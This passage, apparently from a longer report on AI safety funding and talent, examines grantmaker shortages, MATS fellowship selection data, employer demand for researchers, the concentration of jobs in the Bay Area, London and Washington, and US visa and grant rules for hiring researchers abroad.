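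Unspent money is slightly easier to trace. The balance left in the Long-Term Future Fund is a poor guide to other funders, because the fund is winding down. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* is more informative. The organisation, now called Coefficient, planned to spend about $40 million over five months in 2025, and offered substantially more if the applications were good enough. It evidently thought it might not receive enough good proposals to use all the available money.

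### The argument that grantmakers are scarce

In May 2026 Muehlhauser argued that a shortage of grantmakers now holds up most of the new money. He expected a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, which would pay dozens or hundreds of people. If Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, that money usually goes unspent for another year. When a strong candidate turns down an offer, Coefficient often hires nobody instead, and it regularly ends hiring rounds with fewer hires than it planned.

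Hazell had estimated in March that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders, advisers and similar roles. He said the estimate took him 20 minutes and that he had low confidence in it. The philanthropic funders in the previous section's table expect to give about $1.78 billion in 2026. That is $30 million to $59 million for each of the 30 to 60 people, so Muehlhauser's lower figure is plausible.

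By Muehlhauser's own account, the $30 million would usually still go out without the new grantmaker, but a year later. The value of the hire is therefore not the full $30 million but the benefit of granting it a year sooner, and perhaps of choosing better projects. The earlier start matters a great deal if the full automation of AI research comes within a year or two, as he reports many people at AI companies expect. It matters less to a donor who expects slower change. Dollars are also a rough measure of a grantmaker's work, since Coefficient's single grant of $160 million to Resolution is more than five times what he expects a new grantmaker to move in a year.

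Funders have been hiring, but the money has often grown faster. Hazell estimates from archived staff lists that Coefficient's programme staff for catastrophic risks, which include biosecurity, roughly doubled or slightly more between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports faster growth since then: Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical AI safety team tripled. Zurek suggests that growing any faster might reduce quality, though she calls this a guess.

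Hazell says funders hire slowly partly because a grantmaker's judgement about a person or a plan is hard to check quickly, and a mistake can cost millions. A researcher's work is easier to oversee because a manager can check a paper before anyone acts on it. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* adds that there is no well-developed route into grantmaking. But Hazell concedes that Coefficient has probably hired too slowly in the past and possibly still does, so it may have caused some of the shortage itself.

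### Do known organisations still need money?

Alexander, who has been a part-time recommender for SFF, was not persuaded. He asked why good, well-known organisations still need money if millions are sitting in an account. He named five, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. Those grants would distribute $50 million, more than Muehlhauser's minimum for a new grantmaker's first year, and nobody would have to search for a founder.

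Muehlhauser would not discuss particular groups. Besides the renewal delays described earlier, he said some organisations could do useful work with more money, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Another reader, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of Alexander's five groups, most of them within the past year. METR is also a weak example, since its chief executive has said it could already raise the money to grow.

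Still, Muehlhauser concedes part of the objection in his answer. When Coefficient holds back money because it expects to find better uses for it, the money goes unspent because of Coefficient's standard for grants. Hiring more grantmakers would release that money only if they found or created projects that met the standard.

Alexander's other question was about SFF, which recruits people like him for a month or two to recommend millions of dollars in grants. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF is doing harm and should stop. Muehlhauser replied that, as far as he knew, SFF makes nearly all its grants in response to applications, while at least on his own team, most of the new staff time would probably go into strategy and creating organisations. This is a good answer, because someone who can choose well between applications in a month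 may have no time to recruit a founder.

But it also suggests that Coefficient could leave more applications to part-time evaluators. Lightcone Commons will try this with about $20 million in its first round. It pays evaluators 2% of what they recommend, or about $400,000 in total if donors follow the recommendations. Zvi (2026), who first worked as an SFF recommender in 2021, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that better software, including AI tools, helped a lot in SFF's 2026 round.

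### Are there already enough grantmakers?

Marcus Abramovitch, another reader, extrapolated McAleese's counts to about 1,400 full-time workers and assumed 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each. If an average organisation has ten employees, that is about three organisations per grantmaker. Many of the workers are also at labs, other companies or government bodies that don't need grants. Abramovitch thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more, especially as many grants are renewals.

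The Coefficient grantmaker cb answered that 1,400 was probably too low. That correction helps less than it seems to, since some of the uncounted people work at labs, which pay their own staff. The stronger reply was that the ratio should use the number of people who could work in AI safety if someone funded them, because grantmakers also bring new people into the field. Abramovitch replied that this number has no obvious limit, and that at some point a field has too many people giving out money and too few doing the work. He also suggested that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, some grantmakers should run projects themselves.

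Neither ratio measures how much work a grantmaker has. Typical grants under Coefficient's governance call ranged from $200,000 over one year to $4 million over two. Moving $30 million would take about 8 grants at the top of that range and 150 at the bottom. One person could easily manage 8 grants but could hardly investigate 150 in depth.

Aaron Scher, whose comment comes closest to the main disagreement, thinks the field has plenty of money and few strong applicants. If so, hiring more grantmakers to read applications would add little, and the case for hiring them depends on whether they can create good organisations that would not otherwise exist. He would want much more evidence that they can before taking a grantmaking job.

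There is little public evidence of what grantmakers achieve. Muehlhauser reports "strong success" but names no examples in his post, and Hazell says that many of the most impressive ones are too sensitive to publish. Hazell's main public example is MATS, but students, not Coefficient, came up with the idea for it. That is a good argument for small grants to people with their own ideas, which Coefficient now has less time to make.

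Coefficient's commitments since May, including the $352 million in August, also suggest that the shortage of grantmakers is less severe than Muehlhauser's post implied. More staff might have raised the total further, but the shortage clearly didn't stop the money from going out. It probably has more effect on which projects get funded than on the total, because large grants to organisations that Coefficient already knows can proceed while small or unfamiliar projects have to wait.

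### Would lower standards help?

Buhl asked why Coefficient does not simply investigate less. Hazell had the impression that AI safety funders already do less checking than they did a year earlier.

How thoroughly grantmakers should investigate depends on how much harm a failed grant does. Suppose a grantmaker who investigates thoroughly makes 20 grants a year, of which 16 succeed, and one who investigates briefly makes 40, of which 26 succeed. If a failed grant only wastes money, and money is plentiful, brief investigation is better because it produces ten more successes. If each failure does as much harm as a success does good, the two methods are equally good, since 16 minus 4 and 26 minus 14 both equal 12. With these invented numbers, thorough investigation is better only if a failure does more harm than a success does good. Some grants could be that harmful. One reader cited Coefficient's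 past grant to OpenAI as a decision that looks bad in hindsight. Paying a researcher's salary for a few months to test an idea carries much less risk, so it makes sense to check such grants lightly.

Funders could also divide the work differently. *What's wrong with grantmaking* points out that applicants now have to identify a gap in the field, design a project to fill it, and be the right person to run it. Someone good at only one of these may fail at all three. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, separates these tasks. It pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, whether or not the proposer wants to run the project, and then helps find a leader. If this works, grantmakers would mostly need to judge whether a person can carry out a plan that others have already examined.

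The standard for hiring grantmakers is also open to question. Robi Rahman asked why Coefficient doesn't offer the job to the runner-up when its preferred candidate declines. Muehlhauser said it sometimes does, but it won't hire anyone below its standard, partly because managers have little time to supervise new staff. Rahman replied that it should then hire more managers.

Muehlhauser had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. In June a rejected applicant posted what appears to be Coefficient's rejection email, which mentioned over 1,500 applications for roles that also covered biosecurity. This number doesn't prove the applicant's claim that the shortage was imaginary, because most of the 1,500 may have been unsuitable. Coefficient has not published how many came close to being hired, so outsiders cannot tell whether it lacked suitable candidates or turned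 them away.

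## Which people are scarce, and why are so many applicants rejected?

AI safety employers mostly want people who can work with little supervision, and most applicants have had no chance to show that they can. John Teichman gives the fullest account of this problem, based on interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. He conducted them for MATS, the organisation that runs the MATS research fellowship. MATS chose the interviewees' organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included frontier labs, think tanks and government bodies. Teichman calls the result a synthesis of impressions and rarely says how many interviewees held a view.

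### Why employers prefer people they know

Teichman's explanation starts with supervision. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so an organisation may have money for twelve juniors but supervision for eight, as in the earlier example. An organisation whose seniors have no time left can't hire someone who needs help choosing experiments or noticing mistakes. A bad hire also does more harm there, by taking up supervision that a better junior could have had. Employers therefore want strong evidence that a candidate can work alone. Teichman's interviewees trusted their own experience of working with someone, or the word of a colleague whose standards they knew, more than interviews, degrees or even published papers. Letters from professors helped little, since professors tend to praise all their students.

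Scarce supervision leads employers to reject capable people. Suppose a good hire adds one researcher's worth of work and a bad one loses the team the same amount by wasting supervisors' time. Hiring is then worthwhile if the candidate is more likely than not to be good. If supervision is so scarce that a bad hire loses the team three times what a good one adds, the candidate needs a better than 75% chance of being good. The employer now rejects a stranger with a 70% chance, although most such strangers would have done well, and hires a former collaborator with an 85% chance.

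Rejecting an unknown applicant makes sense for the employer, but then nobody finds out how good the applicant is. Each organisation would gain if another hired and tested newcomers first. Fellowships do some of this testing, because a mentor watches a fellow work for about three months. Teichman's interviewees disagreed about the right length. Some thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them see four or five times as many people. Teichman also suggests that mentors write a structured evaluation of every fellow, so that other employers could compare fellows.

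People with contacts in the field have a modest advantage in MATS admissions. For the summer 2026 cohort, people applied to particular mentors, who ranked those they might take. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the others. Much of the gap arose because applicants who dropped out early often had not submitted references. Among applicants for empirical research who reached the mentors, having such a referee made little difference. Using it to guess which of two applicants a mentor had ranked would give the right answer about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Mentors choosing fellows may rely on references less than employers filling permanent jobs do.

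Some jobs go unfilled for reasons other than supervision. Teichman found some large organisations that had room for more people but could not hire them because of internal headcount limits. Frontier labs also need engineers who can build safety measures into their products without making them worse at other tasks. The labs mostly choose these engineers from their existing staff, because nobody can learn that work outside a lab.

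### How demand changed between 2024 and 2025

Teichman's study updates *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), for which MATS held 31 interviews with senior people in the field during the winter and spring of 2024. *Talent Needs* sorted researchers into three types, which Teichman also uses.

| Type | Main strength | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
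|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Runs many experiments quickly and adjusts to the results | Highest at labs and small organisations | Still high, but employers expect AI to take over much of the work |
| Connector | Develops new research directions from theory and evidence | Low, except for people with a strong record | Most technical organisations expect it to rise within two years |
| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, and communicates well | Highest at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing, especially in governance |

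In 2024 many interviewees said they wanted something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. Most small organisations had formed around the ideas of one Connector and did not want another. MATS decided to favour Iterators in admissions. Less than two years later, labs told Teichman that they still wanted Iterators but expected AI to replace much of the Iterators' work. They were looking for people who could also choose good research questions.

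Teichman told a reader that MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up, but that he thought they were right in direction and subject to change. Such changes matter to applicants because learning to do useful research usually takes years, longer than employers' preferences seem to last. The 2024 interviewees disagreed about future needs.

The shortage of supervisors also looks worse than it did in 2024. MATS began its study that year partly to check the common claim that the field mainly lacked research leaders, and found that this was only partly true, mostly at mid-sized organisations. By late 2025, Teichman called the lack of supervisors a major bottleneck for technical organisations in general. This could be because many more juniors had entered the field, or because the interviewees were different.

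A member of Anthropic's interpretability team had already objected in 2024 that managers were the most important people that team was trying to hire. One of the study's contributors replied that a manager makes room for five to ten Iterators, so a field that needs both will need many more Iterators. Both can be right, because the contributor was counting posts, while the Anthropic researcher was asking which single hire would help most. A talent constraint is defined by how much a single hire would help, and the contributor thought a manager could be worth two and a half to five ordinary employees by that measure.

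Another reader wrote that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An employer can report its own vacancies, but has no reason to report that the field needs a competitor with a different research programme. This limit applies to both studies.

### What AI agents do to the demand for juniors

Employers now put more weight on experience, partly because AI agents can write software with little human help. Teichman's interviewees found that senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors did. A senior engineer notices when an agent has designed a program badly and corrects it, while a junior often accepts code that someone later has to rewrite. Within two to five years, interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people who can pick promising research directions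 and check what AI systems produce.

The reasoning is plausible because juniors and agents both need a senior to check their work. If an agent can run an experiment that the senior would have given to a junior, the junior adds less than before. But the interviewees were giving their impressions of late-2025 tools, and Teichman offers no measurements. Agents that make fewer design mistakes would need less checking, and a junior could then use them nearly as well as a senior.

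Acting on this prediction is also risky for the field. People become senior researchers by doing research, usually as juniors on someone else's team. If most employers stop hiring juniors because agents are cheaper, they will have fewer experienced people to hire later, when they expect to need them more.

### What acceptance rates show

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical fellowships in 2026, and that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The acceptance rate comes from Zurek's own research, which she had not yet published. It fits the figures from Pivotal, a research fellowship that reports usually accepting about 3% of applicants and puts the rate at similar programmes at 1% to 5%.

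Because people can apply to several fellowships, these rates don't mean that the field turns away more than 30 people for each one it accepts. If 1,000 people all apply to the same ten fellowships, each with 30 places, every fellowship accepts 3%, but 300 of the 1,000 get in somewhere if nobody takes two places. Nobody seems to have published how many fellowships a typical applicant tries, so the chance of getting into at least one is unknown.

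Applicants commonly apply to several fellowships, because much of the work carries over. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), an applicant reports spending 22 hours on the MATS application, including four on the general form and 13 on applications to individual mentors. The applicant advises others to write the MATS form carefully, since most fellowships ask similar questions and the answers can be copied.

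Some people also reapply after a rejection, so someone who gets in on the third attempt counts as two rejections and one acceptance. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants for the summer 2026 cohort had applied before, and that mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. The returning applicants may have improved, or the weaker ones may have given up, so the figures don't show that reapplying helps. Repeat applications will probably become more common now that MATS (2026) is moving to three cohorts a year.

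MATS has published the best data on who drops out at each stage. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screening by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test or interview from at least one mentor's group | 519 | 23.6% |
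| Ranked by at least one group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list. They are the clearest evidence that MATS turns away people it could use, because a mentor's group had assessed them and chosen to rank them. With more mentor time, MATS could have made half again as many offers from the ranked applicants alone. The 615 who reached the mentors but went unranked are harder to interpret. Some were presumably unsuitable, and others may have chosen a mentor with one place and several better applicants.

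When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd, who leads the program, wrote that many of those rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. The acceptance rate has fallen since. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, completed applications rose from 878 to 2,210 in three cohorts. MATS is therefore probably rejecting more proficient applicants now, unless nearly all the additional applications were weak.

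Zurek reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, and that at least a few policy fellowships did so despite receiving plenty of applications. More money would not help the applicants these programmes reject unless the programmes also changed their standards or how they find candidates.

### How well can anyone pick the right applicants?

Many rejections near the cutoff are probably a matter of luck. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three cohorts, the applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the differences in ratings. Each sample had only 55 to 67 fellows, so these percentages are rough. MATS concludes that it can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking applicants within the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

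The comparison somewhat understates what an application can reveal, because only admitted fellows have ratings, and MATS had already rejected the applicants with the weakest records. If it had admitted everyone, performance would have varied more, and the applications would have predicted it better. The same problem affects the most striking finding in MATS's analysis of five cohorts (MATS, 2026). Scores on a standard coding test strongly predicted who got in, but had almost no relation to how well fellows did afterwards. MATS recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it, which seems reasonable for choosing between good programmers, but the finding doesn't show that people who fail the test would do equally well.

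One rejection from a selective programme is weak evidence about the ability of an applicant near the cutoff, but applicants seldom know how near they were. Zurek suggests that programmes tell rejected applicants who met the standard that they did, send them a list of similar fellowships, or let them skip the first stage elsewhere. MATS could learn a lot by following its 63 waitlisted applicants for a few years. If their work was as good as that of the fellows ranked just above them, that would show that the limit is the number of places.

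### Shortages in other kinds of work

Outside senior research itself, the evidence of scarcity is probably strongest for research managers. Teichman's interviews, the 2024 reply from Anthropic and research by the training organisation BlueDot, cited by Zurek, all suggest that a shortage of supervision limits hiring. Zurek adds that a good research manager need not be an excellent researcher. If she is right, some people who fail to get research posts could do more good as managers, and employers could look for managers among people with modest publication records.

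The main evidence for a shortage of security specialists comes from job advertisements. Zurek cites an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board in which nearly half of the posts at AI labs asked for information-security skills. This shows that labs want those skills, but not that the posts stay unfilled. Very few AI safety programmes train people in security, although many people are trained in it elsewhere. Zurek also notes that AI models with strong hacking abilities could change security work in ways nobody had forecast well.

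Policy organisations told Teichman that they lacked people who understood both AI and government. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make a rule. Reading can't fully replace working in government, because much of the knowledge concerns timing, personal relationships and procedure. But Teichman held few governance interviews, and the most detailed public account of hiring needs that Zurek could find dates from 2023. She says she is less certain about this part of the field than about any other.

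Operations staff handle an organisation's finances, contracts, recruitment and programmes. Zurek finds, from her five interviews with senior operations professionals and other unpublished material, that organisations can usually hire an accountant or lawyer from outside the field, but want people who already know AI safety to manage programmes and talent. The hardest post to fill seems to be head of operations or chief of staff, because candidates are either committed juniors or experienced people with no particular interest in AI safety. A vacancy in either role can also stop an organisation from hiring researchers.

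It is doubtful whether these jobs need people from inside the field. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* reported in 2024 that the general labour market had a good supply of Amplifiers, and that organisations often successfully hired people with little exposure to AI safety. Yet too few Amplifiers were arriving to meet demand. Readers of Zurek's review also questioned her claim that almost no pools of fieldbuilders existed outside AI safety and effective altruism. She replied to one that experienced fieldbuilders exist elsewhere but are hard to find, partly because few have "fieldbuilding" in their job titles. Another reader still disagreed, writing that tens of thousands of people do this work in environmental, labour, religious and other movements, and suggesting that employers might be looking in the wrong places.

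The case for a shortage of founders is the weakest, as the earlier discussion of grants explained. In its review of the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS reported that mentors thought 16% of the fellows they evaluated could start a new AI safety organisation within a year, which suggests that potential founders are fairly common. A mentor's belief that someone could do this is a low bar, though, and Zurek points out that leaders take on more risk than researchers without more pay or status in return. MATS is now trying to produce more founders through a founding and fieldbuilding track that started this autumn. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that Amplifiers were the easiest gain for people who want the field to grow.

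### What experienced outsiders run into

Two people who were trying to enter AI safety have studied hiring for generalist jobs from the perspectives of both employers and applicants. Their first round, in 2026, had seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written reply. Most came from fieldbuilding and governance organisations. Nearly all the participants said people usually get these jobs through personal connections. Open advertisements had worked badly for them, but one head of a small research organisation reported no shortage, having just filled a post through a referral.

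The participants disagreed about what to look for in applicants. Some prioritized commitment to reducing AI risk, because they thought a new employee could learn the rest. Others prioritized professional skill, because they thought nobody would accept the field's lower salaries without some commitment. Several thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while management experience takes years to acquire. Participants disagreed about whether this was true of research managers. An applicant with 15 years in industry could therefore be an obvious choice for one employer and fail the first screening at another.

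The same two people interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into the field, and seven people on the employers' side. Thirteen of the professionals, with 15 years of experience on average, called it the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight hiring stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Most interviewees had come forward after reading the first set of findings, so people with frustrating experiences are probably overrepresented.

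Employers gave evidence for both explanations of the rejections. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager said that at least 20 candidates in each round looked qualified to go further, which is hard to reconcile with a simple lack of people. But another organisation found that applicants with impressive careers did surprisingly badly in paid trial work, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. This gives employers some reason to distrust outside experience, but it also suggests that they should test more people from unfamiliar backgrounds.

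### Is the shortage real?

Senior researchers are probably scarce. METR offers salaries in the range that labs pay and still reports that it can't find enough people. Paying more might only attract researchers from other safety organisations, which would help METR without enlarging the field. The supply grows only when someone comes from outside safety research or when a junior researcher gains experience, which takes years.

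Low pay is a better explanation for the lack of experienced managers and operations staff. MATS pays its fellows $5,000 a month for ten weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. That is generous for a student, but for many people with a career and children it is a large pay cut with no guaranteed job afterwards. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that fellowships don't work for such people for this reason. It proposes that organisations invite professionals with strong records to short workshops, then pay for their move into the field. One reader was sceptical because the difficulty of getting in also selects for commitment, but conceded that family obligations can stop even very committed people. Employers who use this difficulty to test commitment therefore also lose some of the experienced candidates they say are missing.

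It is harder to tell whether employers are unwilling to train people or unable to. A small non-profit may have no senior staff with time to train anyone. But an organisation that spends two years training a junior can also lose them to a lab that pays more, so every employer has a reason to leave training to others. Donors can fund training that employers would not, and fellowships largely work this way. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so even there a mentor takes only one or two. Most mentors have full-time jobs elsewhere. Paying a few experienced people to supervise fellows full-time might therefore create more places than recruiting more applicants or part-time mentors.

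Most of this evidence comes from organisations that train people or depend on donors who pay for training. Teichman's report ends with an appeal for donations, and its conclusion that fellowships play a crucial part in hiring suits MATS. The findings that MATS has little to gain from reporting deserve more trust than the praise of fellowships. MATS mainly trains newcomers, yet it reports that employers want seniors and expect to need fewer juniors, and it publishes data that make its own selection look partly like guesswork. The generalist interviews come from two applicants with the opposite interest, since they wanted employers to value people like them.

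Vacancy data would do more to answer these questions than further interviews. If employers published how long their posts stayed open, what salary they offered, how many finalists they judged good enough and how many of those turned the job down, outsiders could tell whether posts were hard to fill because suitable people were scarce, the standard was high or the salary was low. No organisation seems to publish all four.

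Some applicants would be rejected however able they were, because of where they live. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts people who can't get a visa, are in the wrong country or can't come at the right time in a separate group, because their rejection isn't evidence about their talent.

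## Why are the jobs concentrated in a few cities?

Most AI safety jobs seem to be in the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Washington, but nobody seems to have published a good count by city. The largest collection of vacancies is in Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), which covers three years of advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. Zurek sorted them by skill and type of employer, but not by place. Public bodies, mostly American and British, posted 386 of the jobs. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has its main office in London, posted 215 of those, or nearly 6% of all the postings. Zurek warns that some jobs appear more than once and that many others, especially senior ones, never reach a public job board.

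AISafety.com's job board gives each role's location but no totals. A copy from spring 2026, *Jobs* (2026), includes a head of communications role in the Bay Area, a research programme in London and a junior policy post in Washington. Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations* lists 117 organisations in 16 countries, at least 48 of them American and 13 British. This directory is a poor guide because it includes duplicates, web forums and general think tanks, and it doesn't give cities.

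Better figures exist for AI jobs in general. *AI Hiring Geography* (unitedideas, 2026) counted roughly 4,900 AI jobs in the second quarter of 2026. The table is only a rough guide because the file identifies its compiler only by username and doesn't explain how the jobs were chosen.

| Place | Share of AI jobs | Average advertised salary | Jobs with a salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 48.2% | $243,000 | 1,590 |
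| New York | 10.0% | $226,000 | 341 |
| Remote, within the US | 7.7% | $213,000 | 302 |
| London | 5.6% | $236,000 | 16 |
| Remote, anywhere | 4.7% | $198,000 | 120 |
| Boston | 3.1% | $201,000 | 127 |
| Washington | 0.8% | $232,000 | 29 |

AI companies are more spread out than these jobs. Site Selection's *Bay Area Bonanza* counts 70 of the 500 highest-valued AI companies in San Francisco and at least 52 more in other Bay Area cities, compared with 44 in New York and 19 in London. Safety jobs are probably distributed differently from both. Washington's share must be higher, because so much of the field's policy work happens there, and London's probably is too.

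The evidence for fellowships is clearer but covers fewer programmes. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, most of its fellows work in Berkeley, and the others work in London, usually because their mentor is there or they prefer the UK. A recent cohort had about 120 fellows, which means more than 60 in Berkeley.

### Labs, donors and mentors

The Bay Area had AI companies and rich donors before it had many safety researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on AI safety, began in Georgia and later moved to the Bay Area, apparently to be nearer its donors. OpenAI and Anthropic grew in San Francisco, and Coefficient Giving is headquartered there. London has Google DeepMind, which started there in 2010, and the AI Security Institute.

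New organisations tend to form where experienced people already live. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the origins of one such organisation, METR. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. METR's own founder and several of its researchers also came from frontier labs.

Researchers who live near a lab get to know people who work there, which helps because many employers prefer candidates they already know. Living nearby does not give outsiders access to the lab's models. According to Transformer, even some lab employees say they have little more access than academics do.

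Concentration also makes changing jobs easier. *Location Discussion Takeaways*, a contribution to a debate about leaving the Bay Area, describes its writer's work at four organisations in the same social circle. The programmer Oliver Habryka had also worked at four organisations in that circle, though not the same four. He thought it very unlikely that he would have restarted LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish, if he had not known one particular person socially.

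These stories show that chance meetings can matter, but they come from people who moved to the Bay Area and did well there. Nobody can list the projects that never started because the right people lived in different countries.

Fellowships add to the concentration. For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS assigned fellows to Berkeley or London according to their mentors' preferences. Most of those mentors have jobs in the field, so newcomers train in the cities where the employers already are, and have friends and possible employers there when they look for a job. MATS says that daily contact with other fellows and local researchers is a core part of the programme, though many mentors are open to remote fellows. According to its listing, *Safety Fellowship*, OpenAI's new fellowship was open to people working in Berkeley or remotely, so at least one lab thinks outside researchers can do useful work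 remotely.

### Policy jobs

Policy work has a stronger reason to be in a particular city because staff need regular contact with officials and legislators. Employers also often expect candidates to have worked in government, for instance as interns, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. That experience is hard to get for someone who has never lived in Washington or Brussels.

Citizenship is a separate barrier because the United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens. A foreigner with a work visa can join a Washington think tank but usually can't take a job that involves classified information. This matters for AI because testing whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks can require such information.

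### A foreign researcher with an American job offer

A Berkeley employer that wants to hire a machine-learning researcher in Kraków, Poland, would usually have to apply for an H-1B visa. The visa is for people with specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree, and it lasts three years and can be extended for three more, as JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026) explains. Congress allows 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities.

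To hire a researcher on an H-1B visa, most companies must first enter her in a lottery in March, and she can start in October at the earliest. If she gets an offer in December, she must wait at least ten months and may still lose the lottery. Under rules from December 2025, her chance also depends on her pay. Candidates get four entries if the job is at the highest of four official wage levels, but only one if it is at the lowest, according to Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026). If each entry had a 10% chance, a candidate at the highest level would have a 34% chance of being selected, compared with 10% at the lowest. This favours labs over small companies that want to hire a junior researcher.

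Universities and non-profit research organisations can skip the lottery and apply at any time of year. A non-profit that mainly does research may therefore be able to hire her sooner than Anthropic could, but one that mainly lobbies or runs courses may not qualify for this exemption.

The employer may also have to pay the $100,000 H-1B fee that President Trump announced in September 2025. A month later the government limited it to new petitions for people outside the United States, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*. The fee would therefore apply to the researcher in Kraków but usually not to a Polish student finishing a degree at Berkeley and changing to an H-1B there.

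Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B visa fee is legal. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, but one in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026 as an unlawful tax. Trump extended the fee for another year in September 2026, and a judge in California then blocked the extension. As of 4 December 2026, the government could not enforce the fee, according to Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm. The government has appealed, and *US Courts Block Trump’s $100,000 H-1B Fee As Visa Approvals Resume* (Kessie, 2026) reports that the immigration agency would collect the fee again if the rulings were overturned.

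If the fee comes back, it will hurt non-profits most. AIP notes that the 2025 version had no general exemption for universities or non-profit research organisations. A $100,000 fee would add 28% to the cost of three years' salary for a non-profit that pays a researcher $120,000 a year, compared with 7% for a lab that pays $450,000.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a different fee of $103,265 for every petition subject to the annual limit. This one would exempt universities and non-profit research organisations. Labs, other companies and other non-profits would have to pay it, even for people already in the country. As of early December it was only a proposal.

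In late October the government began approving H-1B petitions without the $100,000 payment, but some employers were still waiting after the 15 working days promised for faster service, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* (2026). Even after an approval, a researcher abroad usually needs a visa from a US consulate before traveling.

She may have other routes. The O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, has no lottery or annual limit, but she would need evidence such as prizes or influential publications, which many junior researchers don't have. The J-1 exchange visa suits temporary research visits, but some holders must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B.

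Others come as students and then work for up to three years in a scientific or technical job under Optional Practical Training. An October 2026 proposal would charge their universities $70,000 for the first authorisation and $30,000 for each later one, fees the universities could pass on to students or employers, according to National Law Review's *DHS Proposes Significant New OPT Fees for F-1 Students* (2026). If the government adopts the proposal, the fees could close a common way into the American job market for people without a long record.

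A second office abroad avoids much of this trouble. According to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, MATS offered London as a fallback in 2026 for fellows who could not get a US visa. A researcher from Kraków might still need a British visa, but her place would not depend on American court rulings.

### Paying a researcher who stays at home

If an American funder instead offers the same researcher a grant to work in Kraków, she needs no visa, but the funder has to follow American tax rules, which depend on who receives the money.

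If her university receives the grant, it can pay her through its normal payroll and deal with Polish tax. An American private foundation, the legal form many rich families use for their giving, then has two main options. It can get written advice, based on documents about the university's activities and finances, that the university is equivalent to an American public charity. Or it can take responsibility for supervising the grant, which means investigating the university beforehand, signing an agreement on how the university may use the money, collecting reports, and telling the US tax authority about the grant. A foundation that does neither can owe a tax of 20% of the grant. The rules are simpler when a state university counts as part of a foreign government.

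If the foundation pays her directly for research, it must normally first get the tax authority to approve how it chooses individuals. One approval can cover many later grants. She may have to register as self-employed, pay her own tax and social insurance, and go without paid holidays. Charities that raise money from many donors have more freedom than private foundations, but they must still show that the money serves a charitable purpose. All American funders must also comply with sanctions.

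If a Berkeley non-profit hires her as a remote employee, Polish employment and tax law will normally apply to her job. The non-profit can register as an employer in Poland, or pay a local company, known as an employer of record, to employ her formally and run the payroll. Kessie mentions such arrangements as a stopgap for workers waiting for an American visa. The non-profit could also hire her as a contractor, but if she works fixed hours under its direction, the Polish authorities may treat her as an employee and demand unpaid contributions.

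These rules make small grants abroad expensive to administer. If the legal work costs $5,000, it adds 1% to a grant of $500,000 but 20% to one of $25,000. A funder can reduce this overhead by giving one larger grant to a local organisation that supports several researchers. The outcome is less uncertain than an H-1B application, since a competent lawyer can usually find a legal way to fund a Polish university. Funders are reluctant to fund people abroad partly because of these rules, but probably more because it is hard to judge and supervise someone whom none of their staff have met.

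### Could $150,000 pay for three professors?

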